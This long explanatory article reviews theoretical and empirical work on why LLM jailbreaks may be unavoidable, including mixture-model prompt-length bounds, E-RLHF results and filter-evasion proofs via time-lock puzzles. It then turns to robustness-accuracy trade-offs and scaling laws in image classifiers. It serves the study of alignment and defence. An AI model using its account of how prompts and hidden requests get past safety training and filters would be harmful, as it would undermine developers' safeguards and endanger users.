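In a hypothetical model, each sentence of the attack is exactly ten times as probable under the bad component as under the good one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component after $k$ sentences are then $10^k\,\alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

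| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad component, starting from 1 in 1,000 | Starting from 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 99% | 9% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 8 | 99.999% | 99% |

If the bad component is suppressed another thousandfold, the attacker needs only three more sentences. Making each sentence weaker evidence for the bad component has a much larger effect. If each sentence were only 1.1 times as probable under the bad component as under the rest of the model, an attacker would need 145 sentences instead of six to raise the bad component's weight from one in a million to 50%.

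Wolf and colleagues prove similar results for two common safeguards. If the developer puts a well-behaved text in front of every conversation, the attack has to lengthen in proportion to that text. If the system generates $n$ answers and shows the best one, the attack grows by $\log n/\beta$ sentences, or two sentences for $n=100$ in the invented model.

To estimate these quantities in real models, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to display a bad behavior and used it as a stand-in for $P_-$. For traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, they estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ at between 5 and 20. Even with the values least favorable to the attacker and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula gives a prompt length of about seven sentences. Prompts sampled from the badly behaved copy made the ordinary chat model misbehave within a few sentences.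 The estimated $\beta$ was also about five times as large for the chat model as for the pretrained one. They therefore conjecture that safety training may have made bad behavior rarer but easier to bring out. The copy only approximates a component inside the model, and opinions about immigration are very different from weapon instructions.

### What "never zero" does not imply

The paper's abstract describes the result as covering any behavior with a finite probability, but the theorem also requires the model to have a persistent bad component. A model that produces a harmful sentence one time in a million, regardless of what came before, has no such component. The theorem does not apply to this model, and no prompt can make the harmful sentence more likely.

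The important assumption is therefore that bad text makes more bad text likely. Safety training might weaken this link, for instance with examples in which a refusal follows a long run of bad text. If that worked, the original failure would have been due to undertraining, even though the theorem applied to the model before this training.

These networks also trivially give every individual text a positive probability. Their last step, the softmax function, gives every possible next token, or word fragment, a probability above zero, whatever the weights. Many systems then discard the least likely tokens, which sets their probabilities to zero. Wolf and colleagues point out that their attack would still work, because the prompt makes the bad continuation likely.

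Real models also accept only a limited amount of text, so the theorem can apply to them only if the required prompt fits. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* lists limits from 8,000 tokens for Llama 3 to a million for Gemini 2.0 Flash, in a 2026 comparison of long-context models. At 20 tokens per sentence, the smaller limit is about 400 sentences. With $\beta=5$, the attack would be too long for that window only if $\alpha$ were roughly $10^{-869}$ or smaller, but with $\beta=0.05$, the measured values of $\alpha$ could be small enough. A finite window thus gives little protection at the values Wolf and colleagues measured, but it could help protect a model trained to react less to bad text in its prompt.

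Removing knowledge also changes the problem. A model that never learned how to make a nerve agent may still have a component that answers such requests, but the explanation would probably be wrong. The theorem is about the model's behavior, and the score it uses need not reflect whether an answer would help anyone do harm.

### *Mission Impossible* and its change to the objective

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, count possible answers instead. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. They make three assumptions:

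- The concept alone determines which answers are possible in the real world, and the query changes only their probabilities.
- After safety training, the model can still give the harmful answers, and few of its possible answers are irrelevant.
- The attacker can move the model's distribution over answers by at most a distance $r$.

A jailbreak succeeds if the harmful answers have a combined probability of at least $p$, so an attacker would need about $1/p$ attempts to get one. Suppose $n$ answers are possible and $n_h$ of them are harmful. Then the chance that a trained model can be jailbroken is at least

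$$1-\kappa\left(1-\Phi\!\left(a+\sqrt{n-1}\;r\right)\right),\qquad a\approx\frac{n_h-1-(n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution below $z$ standard deviations. The factor $\kappa$ measures how heavily training concentrates models in the region that is safe from the attacker, compared with an even spread over all possible distributions.

With 101 possible answers, 51 of them harmful, and $p=0.1$, $a$ is about 13 and $1-\Phi(a)$ is about $10^{-40}$. A jailbreak would be almost certain if training spread models evenly, but safety training is meant to prevent that. If safety training put every model in the safe region, $\kappa$ would be at least about $10^{40}$ and the bound would fall to zero. The theorem therefore allows a perfectly safe model. It shows that such models occupy a tiny part of the space, so training has to be very precise to reach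 them.

Su and colleagues blame the training objective for keeping harmful answers possible. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximizes a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. As Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, recount, the exact solution is

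$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\;e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a safe answer earns 10 points more than a harmful one and $\lambda=1$, training divides the odds of the harmful answer by about 22,000. Halving $\lambda$ raises the divisor to 485 million. With finite rewards it never becomes infinite, however large the network and however much data it has. An attacker can cancel the effect with a prompt that raises the starting model's odds by the same factor. At a factor of ten per sentence, as in the invented model above, a divisor of 22,000 takes five sentences to overcome.

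Here "never zero" follows from the objective. However, lowering $\lambda$ can magnify the effect of errors in the reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the resulting loss can grow exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\lambda$. They also found that three common training algorithms fell well short of the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence on a safety task. Those models could still improve before reaching the limit set by the objective.

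Su and colleagues changed the penalty's reference point. In their method, E-RLHF, the penalty on a harmful prompt compares the model with the starting model when the latter is given the same prompt preceded by a line asking for ethical answers. The reference for harmless prompts is unchanged. They tested E-RLHF with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The attack success rates below are averages over eleven kinds of attack, including plain requests.

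| Test | Starting model | Ordinary preference training | With the changed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 44.5% | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| Attack success, 100 AdvBench prompts | 40.1% | 28.4% | 20.9% |
| Helpfulness score, MT-Bench | 6.3 | 6.8 | 6.6 |

On HarmBench, ordinary training made five of the eleven attacks succeed more often than they did on the starting model. With the changed reference, all eleven succeeded less often than after ordinary training. Using the safety line on harmless prompts as well made the model less safe, so the gain depended on treating harmful prompts differently.

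Since the starting model and the preference pairs were the same, this is fairly good evidence that part of the failure came from the objective. It is not evidence that the model lacked capacity, and Su and colleagues say their analysis places no constraint on the model's capacity. The remaining 37% could have any cause, because they did not test a larger model or more safety data. But they call the size of the safety dataset crucial and say the cost of human labor limits it, which would point to undertraining.

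The theorem also applies to the new objective, because harmful answers are still possible under the changed reference. The same assumption therefore holds at both 42% and 37%, so it cannot explain the difference.

### Filters and guardrails

The main theorems of Wolf and Su concern a model on its own. A deployed system can also filter the model's answers, and later papers examine whether a filter can catch every one that should be blocked.

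In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who hides a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter does not. Under a cryptographic assumption, they prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, some model can be attacked with prompts that such a filter cannot tell apart from the harmless ones. They construct this model for the proof and accept that its behavior may be contrived. They conclude that safety has to come from inside the model, which is an argument for better training.

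*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a program that rewrites prompts before the model receives them cannot leave safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly, and make every prompt safe all at once. Suppose prompts lie on a line, their danger equals their position, and only those below 1 count as safe. The program leaves 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 unchanged, so by continuity it must leave 1 unchanged too. That prompt counts as unsafe, but it is hardly more dangerous than those the developer chose to allow. A stronger result, that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, requires danger to rise steeply near the boundary. The paper lists safety training, changes of architecture, output filters and hard blocklists among the defenses that its theorems do not rule out.

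Vassilev (2025) makes the broadest claim in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, that for any fixed set of guardrails, some harmful prompt will evade them, even in a model with a finite context window. His proof, which adapts Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem on the limits of formal proof, does not establish this. It shows that one cannot verify that every program capable of printing a certain prompt is longer than some number $n$. A guardrail can recognize a request for a bomb recipe without settling that question. It can also block whatever it cannot confirm to be safe, though this leads to over-refusal. With a finite window, a complete list of forbidden prompts exists in principle, although nobody could compile it.

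In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) put several kinds of filter around current models and found that harmful output fell as the filters did more work, then leveled off above zero. They suggest changing what the model can represent. However, they identified harmful answers largely by keywords, and a keyword test that wrongly flags some safe answers can keep the measured rate above zero even when no harmful answers remain. The plateau is also a limit of the filters they tried, and they did not retrain the models to see whether it would change.

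### A permanent problem or a question of cost

Some researchers take these results to mean that the problem is permanent. Su and colleagues call jailbreaking "unpreventable under reasonable assumptions", and Wolf and colleagues write that an adversarial prompt can reverse any realistic alignment process on a model with frozen weights. When NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced his proof in June 2026, he said that some prompt could always defeat the defenses.

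The same researchers also describe the problem in terms of how difficult attacks are. Wolf and colleagues see a "silver lining" in the longer prompts needed to make better-aligned models misbehave. In the NIST announcement, Vassilev sets the goal of making new attacks cost more to find than attackers can afford. Cryptography already accepts attacks that are possible but impractical. For example, a single random guess at a 128-bit key succeeds with probability of about $3\times10^{-39}$.

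Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, reply to Vassilev by letting the defender update the guardrails. Suppose there are $N$ possible attacks, each round of testing finds any given unrepaired attack with probability at least $q$, and every repair works and lasts. Then after $\log(N/\delta)/q$ rounds, the defender has repaired all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a million attacks, $q=0.001$ and $\delta=0.05$, that takes about 17,000 rounds.

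These conditions are hard to meet. At the start, the defender would have to find about a thousand attacks per round on average. If every wording counted as a separate attack, $N$ would be far too large for any test program to keep $q$ at a useful level, so each repair has to cover a whole family of related attacks. Later training can also undo a repair. If the context window keeps growing, the defender eventually repairs any given attack, but others may always remain open. Majumdar and Chavan therefore also calculate how much a defender must spend to make attacking unprofitable.

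The theorems better support the reading based on how much effort an attack takes, though that reading isn't necessarily reassuring. In the mixture model, even enormous suppression of a behavior adds only a few sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. How much a small failure probability matters also depends on how often the model is used and how much harm each failure does. At a billion answers a day, a failure rate of $10^{-12}$ means about one failure every three years, while $10^{-7}$ means a hundred a day. A hundred failures may be tolerable if they are rude replies, but even one may be too many if it produces a usable weapon design.

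A proof that misbehavior is always possible is too weak to diagnose a particular failure. It applies equally to a model that misbehaves after three sentences and to one that misbehaves only after three thousand, and a developer may be able to turn the first result into the second with better data, a different objective or a new model. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) still lists whether robust alignment is mathematically achievable as a fundamental problem.

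## The dispute over accuracy and robustness in image classifiers

Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool, but it usually lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives typical figures for CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, a network labeled 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 0.8% when an attacker could shift each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack to 45.8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 87.3%.

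Between 2018 and 2020, researchers attributed this loss of accuracy to the objective, a shortage of data, and networks that were too simple. They were explaining both why ordinary training produces fragile classifiers and why robust training lowers accuracy, and an explanation of one may not explain the other.

### Accurate features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data in which the most accurate classifier is bound to be fragile. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

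$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } 0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

Suppose $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99.8% of the time. An attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.06 against the label changes that mean to $-0.03y$, and the sign of the average is then wrong more than 99.8% of the time. This change is small compared with the noise in each weak feature, which has a standard deviation of 1. Moving the strong feature by 0.06 does not change its sign.

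This is true of any classifier, however sophisticated. On clean data, the strong feature contradicts the label in 5% of cases. A classifier that is 99% accurate is wrong in only 1% of cases, so when the strong feature and the weak ones disagree, it must follow the weak ones at least four times out of five. Under attack, the strong feature is right in 95% of cases, and in those cases the weak ones indicate the wrong label. The classifier follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

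This argument assumes full knowledge of the distribution, so more data would not help. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for data of this kind, minimizing an ordinary loss gives a linear classifier with under 1% robust accuracy, while minimizing the loss under attack gives one that relies on the strong feature. The fragility is therefore an objective-level failure. Correcting the objective lowers accuracy by a few points, and this loss is a task limit, because no classifier can be both robust and 99% accurate on these data.

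If real images are like this, the loss of accuracy should remain however many images a network trains on. When Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy with few examples, most clearly on MNIST, and began to reduce it with more. This fits their account, but they could only test training sets as large as the existing datasets allowed.

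### Training on labels that look wrong

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether real images contain predictive but fragile features. They altered each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labeled it as that class. A picture that people still see as a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

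| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups a subset of ImageNet's photographs into broader classes. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that in the random version, a little information from visible features can leak into the new labels. The fixed version is stricter because its visible features consistently point to the wrong class, so relying on them would lower the score. The network must have learned from the small alterations, and what it learned also applied to new, unaltered images.

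This is good evidence that fragility doesn't come only from overfitting to a small sample. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, including those an attacker can easily reverse. But the experiment doesn't explain the drop in accuracy that comes with robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe another artificial task in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but training with a standard loss produces an accurate and fragile one, so correcting the objective on that task doesn't reduce accuracy.

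Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They also built attacks that fooled one network but not copies of it trained from other random starting points. Training on images from these attacks gave only 11.3% and 7.8%, so the attacks exploited flaws in a single network and the images contained almost nothing useful about the classes. Such attacks are more common when the attacker can make only very small changes. When color values could change by one step, 64% of successful attacks barely affected the other copies' output. That share fell to 0.2% at eight steps, the usual test. The explanation of Ilyas and colleagues therefore covers nearly all attacks of the usual size but misses many of the smallest.

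Ilyas and colleagues also made a "robustified" training set by rebuilding each image to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on this set produced a partly robust classifier, which they took as evidence that the fragility comes from the data. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the classifier had 42.2% robust accuracy at three steps but only 2.0% at eight, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, which changes the loss instead of the data. They found that the network had gone back to using fragile features.

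### The case for a shortage of data

Raghunathan and colleagues assume that a robust and accurate classifier exists and show that robust training can still lower accuracy when data are limited. Their simplest example is a linear function of three inputs with unknown coefficients $(\theta_1,\theta_2,\theta_3)$. There are too few examples to determine the function, as happens in large networks, so the learner chooses the smallest coefficients that fit.

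Suppose the true values of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are 1 and 0, and the only training example reveals $\theta_3$. The learner sets the other two to zero, which is wrong for $\theta_1$ and happens to be right for $\theta_2$. Now add a correctly labeled example with input $(1,1,0)$, which reveals that $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$. The learner still has to guess how the sum is split, and it picks the smallest coefficients that fit, 0.5 and 0.5. This improves its estimate of $\theta_1$ but worsens its estimate of $\theta_2$. If the second input has ten times the variance of the first, the average squared error rises from 1 to $0.25+10\times0.25=2.75$. One more example, with input $(1,0,0)$, would bring the error to zero.

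If this account is right, the drop in accuracy should shrink as the amount of data grows, and in their experiments on CIFAR-10 it did. They then added 500,000 unlabeled images, used an ordinary network to label them, and trained a second network to withstand attacks on both the original and the added images. This procedure is called robust self-training.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
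|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with the unlabeled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with the unlabeled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The drop in accuracy was 7.9 points without the extra images and 4.6 points when both methods had them. A shortage of data therefore explains a good part of the drop, but the rest could have any of the proposed causes. For weaker attacks, robust self-training was more accurate than ordinary training on the labeled images at every sample size tested. Raghunathan and colleagues also prove that the method eliminates the drop in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabeled data.

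Their curve runs opposite to the one in Tsipras and colleagues' paper, where the drop in accuracy appeared as data grew. Both could be parts of one longer curve. Raghunathan and colleagues mention a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues from the same year, in which the accuracy lost by resisting weak attacks first rises with the amount of data and then falls to zero. Under strong attacks, which can change the true class, the drop in accuracy never disappears.

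In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) examined whether the images themselves force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image of another class, defined as the largest difference in any color value on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 the smallest such distance was 0.212, while the usual attack moves an image by 0.031. On Restricted ImageNet the figures were 0.180 and 0.005. Suppose all possible images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier gives each input the class of the closest possible image. This classifier is perfectly accurate, and it is robust to any change smaller than $r$ because the changed image is still closest to its own class.

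However, the measurement covers only the images in the datasets, and distances within a sample are a weak test in high dimensions. In a sample of 10,000 points from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues with $d=10{,}000$, the closest two points from opposite classes are typically more than 4 apart. That is about 70 times the attack's size of 0.06, yet accuracy and robustness provably conflict in that distribution. Yang and colleagues point out that the classes in the full distribution are not separated, because its noise has no upper limit. For photographs, they have to assume that the images collected represent all possible ones.

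Tsipras and colleagues respond to the argument from human vision by saying that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of artificial tasks. Each task has a perfectly robust classifier, and a simple algorithm learns to label unaltered inputs perfectly, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy across the family.

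Yang and colleagues' training results are stronger evidence for a data shortage than the distances they measured. Like Schmidt and colleagues, they found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had much higher robust accuracy on its training images (about 93%) than on new ones (43.5%). Its ordinary accuracy also fell, from 99.8% to 83.5%. The network was large enough to be accurate and robust on its training images, but that performance did not carry over to new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, helped without new data. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it raised one robust method's ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

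### The case for too little capacity

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) also assumes that robust classifiers exist, but suggests that they have to be more complex than accurate ones. One of his examples uses data like Schmidt and colleagues' black-and-white pixels, in which each of $n$ coordinates matches the label with probability 0.51.

With $n=10{,}000$, the sum of the coordinates favors the correct label by 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 can move the sum by 5,000. Using fewer coordinates limits the damage but lowers accuracy, and Nakkiran proves that linear classifiers of this kind have a strict trade-off between accuracy and robustness. As before, rounding each coordinate before summing undoes the attack without lowering accuracy,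 so the trade-off disappears in a richer class of classifiers that allows rounding.

Nakkiran's other example is close to Degwekar and colleagues' World 2, where robust classification requires a function that no efficient algorithm can compute. He adds that, more realistically, the function might only be too complex for networks of a given size, which would also keep those networks from classifying robustly.

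One could test this explanation by enlarging the network while keeping the data and loss function fixed, and checking whether the drop in accuracy shrinks. Nakkiran ran no experiments, but cites Mądry and colleagues' finding that larger networks were more robust up to a point. Raghunathan and colleagues object that networks must be expressive enough because they can fit even random labels. Bubeck and Sellke's law weakens this objection, since it implies that fitting data smoothly can take far more weights than just fitting them. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence against the explanation, because the drop in accuracy shrank as the data grew, while the type of network stayed the same.

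More recent work gives the capacity argument a possible mechanism. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by assigning them overlapping directions. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so they interfere little, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 1.

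In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in small networks that compress many inputs into a few dimensions and then output a class. The attacks they found closely matched those they calculated from the overlaps between features. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With the number of dimensions fixed, robust accuracy fell as they added classes. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, though it may not be necessary.

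They also studied image networks with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on uninvolved classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. But the overlaps became predictive even in networks without a narrow layer when training penalized large weights more strongly. These networks had 384 dimensions, and the penalty reduced the number they effectively used from 29 to 6. Superposition can therefore come from the training objective as well as from having too few dimensions.

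In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that adversarial training reduced superposition in small artificial networks. Indirect measurements on ResNet18, a standard image network, suggested the same. They argue that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable, because a robust network has to give up some of the features it would otherwise store. A wider network might have room for both. However, they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network and see whether robustness changed too.

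*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measured the set of all possible images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real images of a class varied in roughly 10 to 20. Most images in the set look like noise to people. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, but even the best had about 250, compared with 10 for real images by the same measure. This correlation is compatible with all three explanations: the loss may not penalize confident answers to noise, the training data contain no such images, and a network may be unable to draw a tighter boundary.

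### Helpfulness and safety in language models

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for alignment, and expect good behavior across all possible text to be even harder. Language models show a similar apparent trade-off. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests, the model also refused harmless requests more often. The image dispute suggests that such a result alone is weak evidence that safety must reduce helpfulness.

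Each explanation has a plausible counterpart in text. The tone of a request helps to predict the user's intent, but an attacker can freely change it, as in the engineering version of the question to o3. A model that ignores tone may therefore be somewhat less helpful. A model may also over-refuse because it was trained on too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, or because it is too small to tell them apart.

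To tell these apart, a developer could try the remedies from the invented example one at a time, but hold the attack success rate fixed and measure over-refusal instead. Training on more of those borderline examples would test for undertraining, using a larger model would test for a lack of capacity, and using a reward like Yuan and colleagues' would test for a wrong objective.

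## Training curves and scaling laws for image classifiers

Before changing the data, the network or the objective, a developer can look at how a classifier's errors developed during training. An adversarial training curve plots robust error, the share of images the network gets wrong under attack, during training, with one line for the training images and another for new images. In the standard split of error, high error on the training images mostly reflects approximation and optimization error, while a wide gap between the lines mostly reflects estimation error.

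| Robust error on training images | Robust error on new images | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | About as high | Too little capacity or optimization, or attacked images that no longer fit their labels | A larger network or a longer run, after a look at the attacked images |
| Low | Much higher | Too little data | More data |
| Still falling | Rising | The network is fitting its particular training images | An earlier stop, or more data |
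| Low | Low under the training attack, high under a stronger one | The training attack is too weak | A stronger attack in both training and testing |

Some faults in the objective don't show up in either line. For example, both lines can look excellent even if the set of allowed perturbations leaves out changes that real attackers make.

### Small networks under attack

Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The small networks learned to recognize digits with ordinary training, but when trained against a strong attack, they gave every image the same label, which is right about one time in ten. As the networks grew, the loss on attacked training images fell, even though the attack stayed the same.

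The small networks could not fit even the images they trained on, and a larger network could, which is good evidence of a capacity-level failure. It doesn't show whether the small networks were unable to represent a robust solution or training failed to find one. Schmidt and colleagues' fixed rounding layer made robustness on MNIST much easier to learn, which suggests that a network's structure matters as well as its size.

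### More data, or an earlier stop

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 usually show a wide gap instead, as Yang and colleagues' network did. This is consistent with the theoretical results on how much data is needed for robustness.

A longer run can widen this gap. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, described what researchers now call robust overfitting. After a certain point in training, robust error rises on new images while it keeps falling on the training images. A developer can avoid this by using held-back images to find the best point to stop. The failure is still undertraining in the sense of too little data, but more optimization makes it worse.

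Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) addressed the shortage in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* by adding images that an ordinary network had labeled. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, lists their network at 59.53% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network from the overfitting paper, trained without extra data, scored 53.42%.

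Those two networks differ in more than their data. The leaderboard's entries for *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) allow a closer comparison, because they include the same architecture with and without extra images. This WideResNet-70-16, a common type of image network, has 70 layers, each 16 times the basic width. Extra images raised its robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. It did hardly better than a 34-layer network from the same paper (56.82%) without the extra images, but beat a much smaller 28-layer network by about three points with them. Size therefore seems to have helped little until the networks had more data.

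Robust accuracy has improved since these results. On RobustBench, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 44.04% robust accuracy, and the current leader has 73.71%. The leader also has higher ordinary accuracy, 93.68% compared with 87.14%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports that the average robust network still has ordinary accuracy 7.6 points lower than the same or a similar architecture trained without attacks. None of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in that comparison is newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the current RobustBench leader first. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

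### A scaling law that includes data quality

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) presented the leading network and asked whether the problem remained unsolved only because researchers had not scaled up enough.

The researchers trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 and 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images generated to resemble CIFAR-10. Each network trained on almost every image only once, which removes most of the usual gap in performance between training images and new ones. The researchers therefore had to vary network size and data separately to see which was limiting robustness.

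They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a perfect match scores 0. Their seven image sets ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. The main formula adds quality to the scaling law for language models:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E',\qquad B'=B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta},\qquad E'=E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\varepsilon}$$

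Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $L$ is a loss that combines performance on ordinary and attacked test images. The fitted exponents are $\alpha = 0.24$ for network size and $\beta = 0.23$ for data, the coefficients are $A = 6.69$ and $B = 9.89$, and the irreducible loss is $E = 0.48$. For image quality, $\zeta = -0.28$ and $\varepsilon = 0.16$. The researchers estimated $\zeta$ and $\varepsilon$ from runs on three image sets of differing quality, and the other constants from 40 runs on the best images. The formula also predicted the loss on two sets they had left out of the fit.

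For the largest network, with 316 million weights, and 100 million of the best images, the constants give these values:

| Term | Value | Share of the loss | Effect on accuracy of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size, $A/N^\alpha$ | 0.061 | 8% | +1.9 points |
| Amount of data, $B'/D^\beta$ | 0.109 | 15% | +3.4 points |
| Irreducible term, $E'$ | 0.561 | 77% | None |
| Total | 0.731 | 100% | |

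The last column uses a line that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to predict robust accuracy from loss, $1.2575-0.7496\,L$, which gives 71% at a loss of 0.731. Ten times the data would help more than a network ten times as large, but the irreducible term is more than three times the other two combined.

Better images could lower that term. With perfect images, $E'$ would fall from 0.561 to 0.48. The data term would rise from 0.109 to 0.143, because a network has more to gain from additional good images than from additional poor ones. Overall, accuracy would rise by about 3.5 points, roughly as much as it would with ten times the data at the current quality.

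The fit also showed that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. Using the same amount of computation, the researchers trained a network with 79 million weights on more images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. That part of the old failure was due to undertraining, so enlarging the network would have been the wrong response.

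For their best result, they trained a network with 366 million weights on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic images and CIFAR-10's training set. This took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, which still leads the leaderboard. The formula predicts 73.6% under the attack used in the fits, which takes less computation and usually gives a figure about one point higher than AutoAttack. The prediction was therefore about one point too low for this run, which used five times as much data as any in the main fit.

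### The plateau at 90% and the human study

If $N$ and $D$ go to infinity and the images are perfect, only $E=0.48$ remains, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With the researchers' best images, robust accuracy would plateau at about 84%. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited perfect data, or around 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

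An irreducible term could come from the type of network, the loss function, the training procedure or the task, since none of these changed between runs. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. The people averaged about 64%, well below their scores on the unaltered versions of the same images. Assuming the other 7,371 images would all have been classified correctly, accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46% for the people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

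A typical rater judged that roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. The researchers also used a stricter test for invalid images, in which an image still counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. Some had become too unclear to recognize. In 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class, for instance because a horse had come to look like a dog.

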